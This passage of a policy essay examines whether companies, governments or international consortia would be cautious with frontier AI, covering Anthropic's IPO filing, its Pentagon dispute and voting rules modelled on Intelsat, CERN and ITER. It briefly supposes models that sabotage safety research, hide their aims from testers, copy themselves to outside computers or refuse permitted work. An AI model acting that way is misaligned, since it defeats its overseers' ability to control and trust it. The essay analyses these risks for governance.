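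Commentators disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills called it unusually candid. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that it contained little about the risks to everybody else, and called for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. The filing contained little about those risks because Anthropic had to explain how a catastrophe might affect its business, and harm to people who own no shares is relevant to that only if it leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost sales.

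Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings in its prospectus. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17 percent higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). This does not show that investors thought the danger was small, because even those who believed the warnings had little reason to demand a lower price. People can avoid most business risks by not buying a company's shares, but not buying Anthropic's gives no protection from a global catastrophe. Disclosure therefore puts much less pressure on a company over catastrophic risks than over ordinary ones.

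### When caution pays

Competition rewards some kinds of safety. Few businesses will give an AI agent access to their accounts if it might delete files or leak data. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says a developer whose model misbehaves can face legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and a loss of trust among business customers. Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to win such customers.

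AI companies also share a reputation. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving anyone's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. Each company therefore has an interest in its rivals' safety and a reason to support common rules. But a shared reputation also weakens the incentive to be careful alone, since a careful company may still be harmed by a careless one's accident.

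The threat of regulation is harder to judge. Sellers reports that Anthropic had received an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, and officials had already restricted Fable 5 for a time that summer. But on 29 September, President Trump signed up six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to a one-page accord he called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers only vaguely to future laws. Basu says the accord makes self-regulation the US government's official response to a run of safety failures.

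A powerful customer can also punish a company for restraint. When Anthropic refused to lift its limits for the Pentagon, Trump directed federal agencies in February to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a national security risk. Courts have since issued conflicting rulings on that designation. Anthropic listed the dispute among the risks to its business because other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

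All these rewards depend on what outsiders can see. A customer will notice a model that deletes the wrong files, but not one that serves customers well while sabotaging its developer's safety research.

### The race to the top and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that a company with high safety standards could pull its rivals up. He calls this a race to the top, in which rivals raise their standards because staff, customers or regulators reward it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the idea is for a company to show that a responsible practice is feasible and then use something like market forces to spread it, not to hurry to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. Other developers can adopt safety techniques that the company publishes, and its analyses of risk can help the public oversee the industry.

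Amodei's most specific example is recruitment. Many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so a safety practice that attracts them could plausibly spread to rivals. However, the evidence that this effect is strong is the recollection of an executive whose company benefits from the story, and the essay's account of recruitment gives no example of a practice that spread this way. The pressure should work best on practices that are easy to copy and attractive to applicants. A rival might publish a safety report to hire ten good researchers if the report took little work, but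 it would be much less likely to give up three months of its lead. Researchers may also lose bargaining power as models take over more of their work.

Amodei concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that the strategy of leading the field to gain influence over rivals has a drawback, because a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Judging whether the strategy is justified would require knowing how fast other companies would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody knows.

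*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to an essay in which Amodei called for slower development. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom and believes that Amodei's concern is sincere, but argues that it "clearly takes a back seat" to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share sale. Karpf adds that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, which wants the government to impose its existing tests on everyone, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way. Banks accept resident supervisors because the state compels them to, but Karpf expects voluntary arrangements to end more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited before Enron's collapse in scandal.

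The charge of self-interest is weaker than it looks. A rule that makes rivals match a company's precautions helps that company, but it also removes the competitive disadvantage of taking them, which is the remedy that follows from the race models. It would be more worrying if Anthropic supported only rules that placed no burden on it. The November essay partly answers Karpf by proposing legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and by announcing some voluntary first steps. The prospectus, however, supports Karpf's central point. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow the frontier only if the whole industry does. That is a reasonable position for a company in a prisoner's dilemma, but it means that the race to the top does not extend to slowing down alone, the most expensive kind of caution.

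### Can a company's legal form protect safety?

Some founders have tried to keep profit from pushing their start-ups into harmful choices by dividing control and financial rights among entrepreneurs, investors and others, an approach Weiss (2026) calls aligned structuring. Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others affected by the company, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

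Public benefit corporation status lets directors sacrifice profit but gives them little reason to do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the status does not make directors accountable to the public or align their incentives with the public's interests. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to help, so those people cannot sue if the directors neglect it. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the status could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's shares.

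Each company therefore has a body above its board. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that kept control when the company restructured in October 2025. The details below come from Fried and Reiter, Anthropic's prospectus and Mowshowitz.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
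|---|---|---|
| Directors it appoints | All | A majority (four of seven in April 2026) |
| Stake in the company's profits | Shares and warrants | None |
| Power to block decisions | Vetoes on safety, mergers and changes of purpose | None, only advance notice of some transactions |
| What directors must weigh on safety | The mission alone | The mission, shareholders and others affected |
| Who can override it | No investor vote, though state attorneys general can intervene | Founders and employees acting together |

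On paper, the Foundation is much the stronger of the two, but Fried and Reiter doubt that it will use its powers soon. Its directors also run the company, and they help decide how the Foundation spends its share of the profits. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that the directors were no more constrained than the 2023 board, and that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the arrangement if it made a share sale difficult. A veto is also of little use if its holders don't hear bad news. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

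The 2023 board did use its power when it dismissed Altman, apparently in part over safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, all but one of the original directors departed, and several prominent safety researchers later left. Employees can therefore pressure a company to move fast as well as to be safe, particularly if they own shares whose value depends on speed. Fried and Reiter compare the episode with one at Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of its Israeli distributor. Unilever's share price fell sharply, and Unilever eventually gave the distributor a permanent right to keep selling the ice cream.

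Fried and Reiter conclude from these cases that guardians nobody can remove may do too much as well as too little, and can end up defeating their own purpose. The sample is tiny, and a boycott of ice-cream sales is weak evidence about a decision to halt a dangerous training run. The OpenAI case is more relevant, and it shows that a legal right to stop a company is of little use if the staff can carry on the same work somewhere else.

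Anthropic gave its shareholders a way to remove the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised on the design, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* a failsafe that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried thinks this makes the arrangement more workable, because trustees who fear removal will not go too far. It also limits what they can do for safety. Investors would probably not remove them if everyone agreed that humanity was in danger, but the evidence is likely to be disputed even when catastrophe is close.

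The share sale moved much of this power to the founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders would receive a special share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders on these matters, but they can still sell, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and to keep employees who are paid partly in stock. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and thinks the trust serves good governance more than AI safety. If so, the structure protects safety for as long as the founders want it to.

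Even a perfect guardian controls only one company. Fried and Reiter point out that rivals without guardians will rush to take any profitable opportunities a guarded company gives up, so guardians at one or two firms may do society little good. Few other companies seem likely to adopt guardians. When Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to found AI companies, neither set up such a structure.

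## Would a government be cautious or hurried?

A government running its own frontier project would escape some of the pressures on companies. It would have no shareholders to satisfy or customers to lose, and it could forbid domestic rivals from pursuing work it had declined to do. But its officials would still have careers to protect, and its leaders would worry about elections or party rivals, and about foreign governments.

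### The case for caution

Governments can pay for an unprofitable project out of taxes for years, so a long delay would not bankrupt them. They also answer for more of the harm than a company's owners do. In the earlier invented example, a training run has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion in damage, and each $5 billion of precautions halves the remaining risk. The American economy is about a quarter of the world's, so if the damage fell in proportion, a US government that counted only losses at home would face an expected loss of $125 billion. It would spend $20 billion on precautions and leave a 1 in 1,600 chance of disaster, compared with 1 in 200 for the company's owners and 1 in 6,400 for someone who counted everybody's losses.

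Officials also have a personal reason to be careful, which political scientists call blame avoidance. Drug approval is the standard example. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug, already on sale in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, very few of them American. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and Congress tightened the law. If Kelsey had instead held up a good drug, some patients would have died for lack of it, but their families would probably never have known.

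A little algebra shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an official expects blame *B* for a disaster and blame *M* for needlessly holding back something safe, and a system has a probability *p* of causing a disaster. Going ahead then carries expected blame of *pB*, and holding back carries (1 − *p*)*M*. The official holds back if

*p* > *M*/(*M* + *B*).

If a disaster brings 99 times as much blame as a needless delay, an official trying to minimize blame will hold back whenever the risk of disaster is above 1 percent. A minister cannot limit that blame the way shareholders can limit their losses from a bankruptcy, by owning less of the company. But because a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to assign blame, the threat of blame deters that risk no better than liability does.

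### Delay is not the same as safety

The FDA reviews other people's drugs and has none of its own to launch, and no foreign power threatens the United States by approving drugs faster. Even so, the agency has faced more of its blame for delay when the victims of delay became visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at its headquarters to demand quicker access to experimental treatments, and the agency soon introduced faster routes for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

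Blame avoidance can also make officials careful about the wrong things. They can often defend themselves by proving that they followed procedure, whether or not the procedure made anything safer. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support classified work. Such vetting protects secrets, but it does not show whether a model hides its aims from its testers. If paperwork delays a purchase by a year, the military gets an older model while the developer continues training the next one.

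Some procedures do reduce technical risk. Before the Pentagon uses a new version of Anthropic's Claude in operations, its own staff and outside cloud providers test how the model responds to prompts that imitate real tasks. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the National Defense University, both chambers' defence bills for 2026 called for AI governance frameworks and teams to assess models, as well as wider adoption. A project that cut its paperwork but kept its tests could become faster without becoming more dangerous, though an official told to remove obstacles may not distinguish between the two.

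### The case for haste

Governments fear one another in a way that companies do not. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind and everyone ends up worse off. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and outsiders cannot tell which one a state is preparing for. Frontier AI may meet both conditions. A model that finds weaknesses in American software so that engineers can repair them can also find ways into Chinese networks. Chinese planners who see only the data centre have reason to assume that the model is meant for attack.

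This fear can arise without a real breakthrough by a rival. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead. Officials may lose a war if they underestimate a rival but waste money if they overestimate one, so the same desire to avoid blame that delays a drug's approval can speed up a weapon's development. In the formula, a feared rival raises *M* because people notice a missed gain when an enemy has made it instead.

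Secrecy lowers the expected blame for accidents. If the public has a one in ten chance of learning about a disaster, officials should expect only a tenth of the blame. In the invented figures that follow, *B* is 99, and *M* is 1 without a rival and 33 with one.

| Risk above which an official holds back | Public would learn of a disaster | Public has a 1 in 10 chance of learning |
|---|---|---|
| No feared rival | 1% | 9% |
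| Feared rival | 25% | 77% |

No government could hide a global catastrophe, so the right-hand column applies to smaller accidents. But those accidents might persuade people to slow down before a larger one. Classification can also keep bad news from people inside a project, as it kept Soviet nuclear operators from learning about a known flaw in their reactors. Engineers who discover a problem may lack permission to discuss it with the colleagues best able to judge it, and a minister may hear about progress only from the manager whose budget depends on it.

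Political leaders have another reason to hurry, because they can claim credit for a success only while in office. A president who pauses development for two years of alignment research faces the political consequences immediately, but a successor may announce the result.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The clearest official call for the United States to race for AGI came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

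The Commission wanted Congress to let the government sign broad, multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The companies would do much of the work, so the contracts would determine whether this was a national project or a subsidy for private projects.

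The recommendation attached no safety conditions to the money. It defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, but did not address how people would keep control of one. The evidence that China was racing to build AGI was also thin. The report's introduction listed AI among several industries in which China sought self-sufficiency and dominance, alongside chips, batteries, aviation and robotics, but did not mention a Chinese AGI programme. The recommendation itself gave China stronger evidence that the United States was racing than the introduction gave about China.

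The Commission only advises, and no such programme is publicly known to exist. Because the Commission's task is to look for threats from China, its members were more likely than most officials to propose a race. But they were also the sort of people a government would consult before starting a national project.

### The Pentagon puts speed first

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" in a memorandum issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

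The memorandum turns this judgement into deadlines and incentives. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Seven leading projects, including one on AI agents that help to plan campaigns and carry out strikes, must report on their speed each month. Officials will rank other AI projects by speed and impact. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and Hegseth lists testing and evaluation among the obstacles.

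Hegseth gave a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he said barriers in areas such as testing were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". An official who insists on another month of tests now risks blame for the delay, which is almost the opposite of the drug regulator's position.

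Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the department measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of each system's effect on military missions. But his memorandum does not require anyone to measure how often the systems fail.

The policy is reasonable to the extent that, if a model helps to schedule repairs and people can switch it off, its flaws may well do less harm than sending soldiers to war with outdated tools. Hegseth was writing about using models that companies had already released, and the unclassified text never mentions loss of control. But the sentence on imperfect alignment sets no limit on how capable or how badly aligned a system can be before caution should take priority. If the department ran a frontier project, its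 managers would bring these habits and incentives to it unless somebody replaced them.

FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* describes a 2021 report of more than 700 pages from a commission on AI set up by Congress. The report's main message was that the Pentagon had to adopt AI quickly or risk losing the next big war.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memorandum also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The department was already arguing with Anthropic about such a clause. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

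American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions before Claude could join a new platform for military staff. Anthropic dropped all except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It already allowed the department to use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence. The two remaining limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, or alter or switch off a model once the department had it.

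Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. Hegseth answered that no supplier should have a veto over the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the department's case more carefully, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations that depend on its product. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change.

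On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, his department would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The department was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th.

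At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to replace it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "we are very close here".

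Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts on 9 March.

| | Law on military procurement | Law on federal supply chains |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation for now | 8 April: judges leave the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
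| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asks for a rehearing on 13 October |

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* gives the date of the first ruling. In August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the company's right to free speech. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin saw no evidence that the government feared this. The government had kept negotiating after the designation, and in April it began working with Anthropic on the Mythos model. Lin also struck down Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors.

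The Washington judges gave the Pentagon much more latitude. The April order, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of vital AI during a war. In September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model would shut down during an operation. The majority also thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

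So the designation still stands under one of the two laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but Lin's ruling removed the wider bans. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had nearly finished moving its classified work to other models. In October, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed a rehearing. The appeals court had not decided whether to grant one by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court probably would.

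### Urgency or authority?

The government acted hurriedly in the dispute, but this does not prove that the military will always choose speed over safety. Hegseth set a three-day ultimatum, and the government penalized Anthropic without first giving it a chance to contest the penalties. Yet officials who cared only about speed would have accepted the two limits and kept using Claude. Hegseth had told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but he would not give up the right to decide, and the department spent months replacing it.

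The dispute is weak evidence of what a government would do if its own researchers warned of a loss of control, because it concerned how the military could use an existing model. Neither side was arguing about whether the next model might escape human control, and Anthropic did not ask the government to delay anyone's training run. Generals who resent a supplier's rules on surveillance might still stop a system that could disobey them, because it would threaten their authority.

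The argument over autonomous weapons is more relevant to that question. Claude's developer said its technology was too unreliable for a lethal task, and the department insisted on keeping the option open. The department had not announced any plan to use Claude that way, so the dispute is evidence of how it treats a technical warning from outside, but not that it recklessly decided to ignore one.

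The government's lawyers argued in court in July that AI models are so vast and opaque that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that in May one judge called Claude "a fundamental black box" and another worried that it was still unpredictable. If they are right, the same concern applies to the models that replaced Claude. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. The department had treated AI's opacity as a reason to distrust one supplier, but not to adopt the technology more slowly.

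Anthropic could at least refuse, publish its reasons and sue, and those options helped even though the outcome was mixed. A team of government employees who thought a system was not ready would have fewer such options.

### What the Chinese state wants

China's leaders want to control AI politically and to catch up with the United States, and the two aims can conflict. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values". They must also undergo a security assessment if their services could influence public opinion. The Communist Party tolerates no independent source of power, so it has a stronger reason than most governments to fear an AI system that nobody controls. It can also stop a Chinese company quickly, because it already steers the industry.

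China's recent policy pursues both AI safety and rapid development. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems of early warning and emergency response. He also called for a national effort to master advanced chips and basic software. In August 2025 China's cabinet set a target for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027. A non-binding official safety framework published the next month warned that people could lose control of AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, promises both support for AI research and stronger safety supervision in the same article.

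The targets for adoption are more specific than the commitments on loss of control, which suggests that catching up is the higher priority for now. The binding rules of 2023 also exempt models that a developer has not offered to the public, including those it uses internally. Testing whether a chatbot repeats forbidden political claims reveals little about whether it would deceive its developers.

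This balance might change if China took the lead. If the race models are right about laggards, a Chinese project that was comfortably ahead would have less need to hurry, and the Party would still want control. This possibility deserves little weight, because a government that had just overtaken the United States might be just as afraid of losing its lead.

China's political system could also keep warnings from reaching the top. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in 2024 that hardly anyone could now dissuade Xi from risking a catastrophic conflict, because the system demands absolute loyalty to one leader. The Commission is American and hawkish, and it was writing about war, but the problem is familiar in China. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. An engineer with doubts about a prestigious AI project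 would have to expect similar treatment, and Xi can halt a project that has become dangerous only if somebody is willing to report the danger.

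## Does slow joint decision-making make a consortium safer?

In a consortium, no single leader could ignore a warning on everyone's behalf, and decisions would probably take longer. Whether this makes a consortium safer depends largely on what happens when the members can't agree. Disagreement prevents a training run if everyone must consent before it begins, but keeps it going if everyone must agree to stop it.

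### Five members and one training run

Suppose that a consortium has five members, and that each has a 0.3 probability of judging the next training run too dangerous. Assume for now that they judge independently. A single decider with the same doubts would let the run proceed 70 percent of the time. If all five must approve, the probability that it proceeds is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, or 17 percent.

If the run is already under way and all five must agree to stop it, the probability that they stop it is

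0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 percent.

Under majority voting, at least three members must object, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16, or 16 percent.

If five governments each independently have a 30 percent chance of objecting to a run, they stop it 83 percent of the time when any one of them can block it, but only 0.2 percent of the time when all five must object. Majority voting stops it 16 percent of the time, less often than the 30 percent for a single decider, because each member is more likely to approve than to object, and majority voting makes the more likely decision more likely still.

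Under a unanimity rule, the default can change in the middle of a project. A run may need every member's consent to begin, but once it is under way, any one member may be able to block a decision to stop it. A consortium could avoid this by dividing a run into stages and requiring fresh approval for each. Belfield describes a technical version in which AI chips start work only after every party has approved the job cryptographically.

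### When members see the same evidence

Real members would not judge independently, because they would all be looking at the same system. Suppose 40 percent of proposed runs are too dangerous, and each member objects to 60 percent of the dangerous runs and 10 percent of the safe ones. Each member still objects to 30 percent of runs overall, but the objections are now concentrated on the dangerous ones.

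| Rule | Dangerous runs that go ahead | Safe runs blocked | All runs that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| All five must approve | 1% | 41% | 36% |
| Majority vote | 32% | 1% | 72% |
| All five must agree to stop | 92% | Almost none | 97% |

Requiring every member's approval blocks nearly all dangerous runs, but also two-fifths of safe ones. That may be worthwhile when catastrophe is close, but members will push for a weaker rule if one nervous partner keeps blocking useful systems. In this case, majority voting blocks more dangerous runs and fewer safe ones than a single decider would. As Condorcet explained in 1785, pooling votes helps if each voter is right more often than not, and hurts otherwise. If each member recognised only 40 percent of dangerous runs, a majority would let through 68 percent of them, compared with 60 percent for a single decider.

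The figures in the table still depend on members making their mistakes separately. If all five rely on one contractor's test report and the tests miss the danger, nobody objects. If members always share one opinion, five are no safer than one under any rule. Politics can have the same effect. Belfield points out that America's East Asian allies depend on it for their defence against China, so they might approve a run that worried them if Washington wanted the run badly enough. A consortium gets much of its protection from members who can test the model with their own staff and are independent enough to say no.

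### What else changes when governments share a project

Partners in a consortium watch one another. Belfield argues that allies and companies would not pay for a project they could not inspect, so its managers would have to produce evidence and defend it. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the US government kept the work secret from Congress and even from the vice president. Partners would also need to know when a training run was due and how much computing power it would use, which would make it harder to hide a run. A dissatisfied partner could leave and say why, but leaving would not stop the run, and the partner would probably lose access to the results.

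Pooling money, chips and staff could also lengthen a consortium's lead over its competitors, though slow decisions would use up some of it. That time is still useful if alignment researchers are working during the negotiations, but a consortium that spends six months of a seven-month lead arguing over contracts will have only one month left to respond if a test goes badly.

When members of a consortium share the benefits of safety, each is tempted to let the others pay for it. In the earlier invented example, a US government that counted only American losses would spend $20 billion on precautions. Suppose it joins a consortium whose members account for half the world economy, twice the American share. If the members counted their losses together, they would spend $25 billion and halve the remaining risk, to 1 in 3,200. If each paid only what was in its own interest, total spending would stop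 at the $20 billion the US would spend alone. Compulsory dues would solve this problem, provided the treaty set aside part of them for safety.

A consortium with more members has more places to steal from, and theft shortens its lead. If each of five governments had an independent 5 percent chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 23 percent. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project.

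Slow decision-making is most dangerous in an emergency. If a model started copying itself to outside computers and the chance of containing it fell by a tenth every hour, an engineer who could act within an hour would have a 90 percent chance of success. Five governments that needed a day to confer would have about an 8 percent chance. A consortium could reduce this danger by letting any member, or the engineer on duty, stop the system at once and requiring everyone's consent to restart it. But a member government could then threaten to halt the project whenever it wanted a larger share of the profits.

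A consortium's decision rules don't bind outsiders. If it pauses for a year because its members cannot agree, a rival a few months behind will overtake it, and the next dangerous training run may take place outside the consortium. A broader membership would reduce this problem but make agreement harder. Forethought considers a global project led by the United Nations less feasible than a coalition of democracies and more likely to stall in the Security Council. It concedes, however, that a coalition is less likely to include China and could therefore lead to racing or conflict.

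### Intelsat and the vote that expired

Governments have run large technical projects together, but never one whose product might escape their control. The most useful precedent for voting rules is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites.

The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes in Intelsat, based on expected use of the network, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. But on budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 percent if the members were deadlocked after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for 60 days but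 could not block it if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported it.

That rule prevented gridlock, which was sensible for satellites. If an AI consortium applied it to training runs, a long disagreement about safety would end with permission to proceed. Intelsat seldom needed its voting rules, since members made most decisions unanimously. It launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969, so joint decision-making is not always slow.

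Intelsat's sponsors also rejected what was probably the quickest route to an international network. The American telephone company AT&T had been developing satellites in lower orbits, but the US government wanted higher ones that stayed fixed in the sky and could serve poor countries with cheap ground stations. The government's reasons were influence abroad and military convenience, not safety, but the case still shows public sponsors overruling a company that wanted to use the technology it already knew.

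Intelsat's satellites closely resemble AI as a commercial technology, but in almost no other way. A failed satellite cost its owners money and endangered hardly anyone. Armed forces launched their own classified satellites, and if the Pentagon did the same with AI, the most dangerous work might happen outside the consortium. Intelsat also gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data, which an AI consortium could hardly do safely. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggested that a joint project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the idea unworkable.

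### CERN's collider

Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people worried that it would create black holes or exotic matter capable of destroying the Earth. CERN commissioned one safety study in 2003 and another in 2008. Both found no danger, mainly because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN, but a panel of outside scientists checked and endorsed it.

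Publishing the collider's safety review was better practice than a company judging its own tests in private, because anyone could read and challenge the argument. The review is weak evidence that a consortium would stop, since the reviewers found no reason to stop and did not delay the collider. AI developers also have no long natural record of superhuman systems doing no harm, comparable to the record of harmless cosmic-ray collisions.

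CERN's response to an ordinary accident is more informative. Nine days after the first beams circulated, a faulty electrical connection caused a helium leak that damaged dozens of magnets. CERN spent 14 months on repairs and then ran the collider at little more than half its design energy until early 2013. It did so even though physicists at an American collider, the Tevatron, were searching for the same undiscovered particle until 2011. So a consortium can hold back even when it has a close rival. But another accident would have wrecked CERN's own machine, which gave it a reason to be careful that is missing when the harm falls on strangers.

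### ITER and the regulator next door

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is the standard example of a slow consortium. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the first experiments in about 2016. The schedule ITER published in 2024 puts the start of research in 2034. Each member builds many of its own components and ships them to France, where they have to fit together.

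Little of this delay came from caution, and some came from faults. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER begin welding the sections of its vacuum vessel. The regulator was concerned about misaligned joints, radiation protection, and whether the foundations could carry the weight of the shielding. French officials had made this stage a hold point, which ITER could not pass without their consent. Later that year ITER announced cracks in cooling pipes, and it eventually had to remove a section it had already lowered into place.

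ITER's founding agreement requires it to obey French nuclear safety law, so the regulator could hold up the project by withholding approval, without a vote among the seven members. An AI consortium could similarly let a regulator in its host country hold up each larger training run. But that regulator would need expertise that few people outside the companies have, and its own government would be one of the project's owners. France had less of a conflict of interest than the United States would have as host, because it took part only through the European Union and had no military advantage to lose by waiting. ITER also had no close rival, and a fusion reactor that fails simply stops producing energy.

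### The F-35

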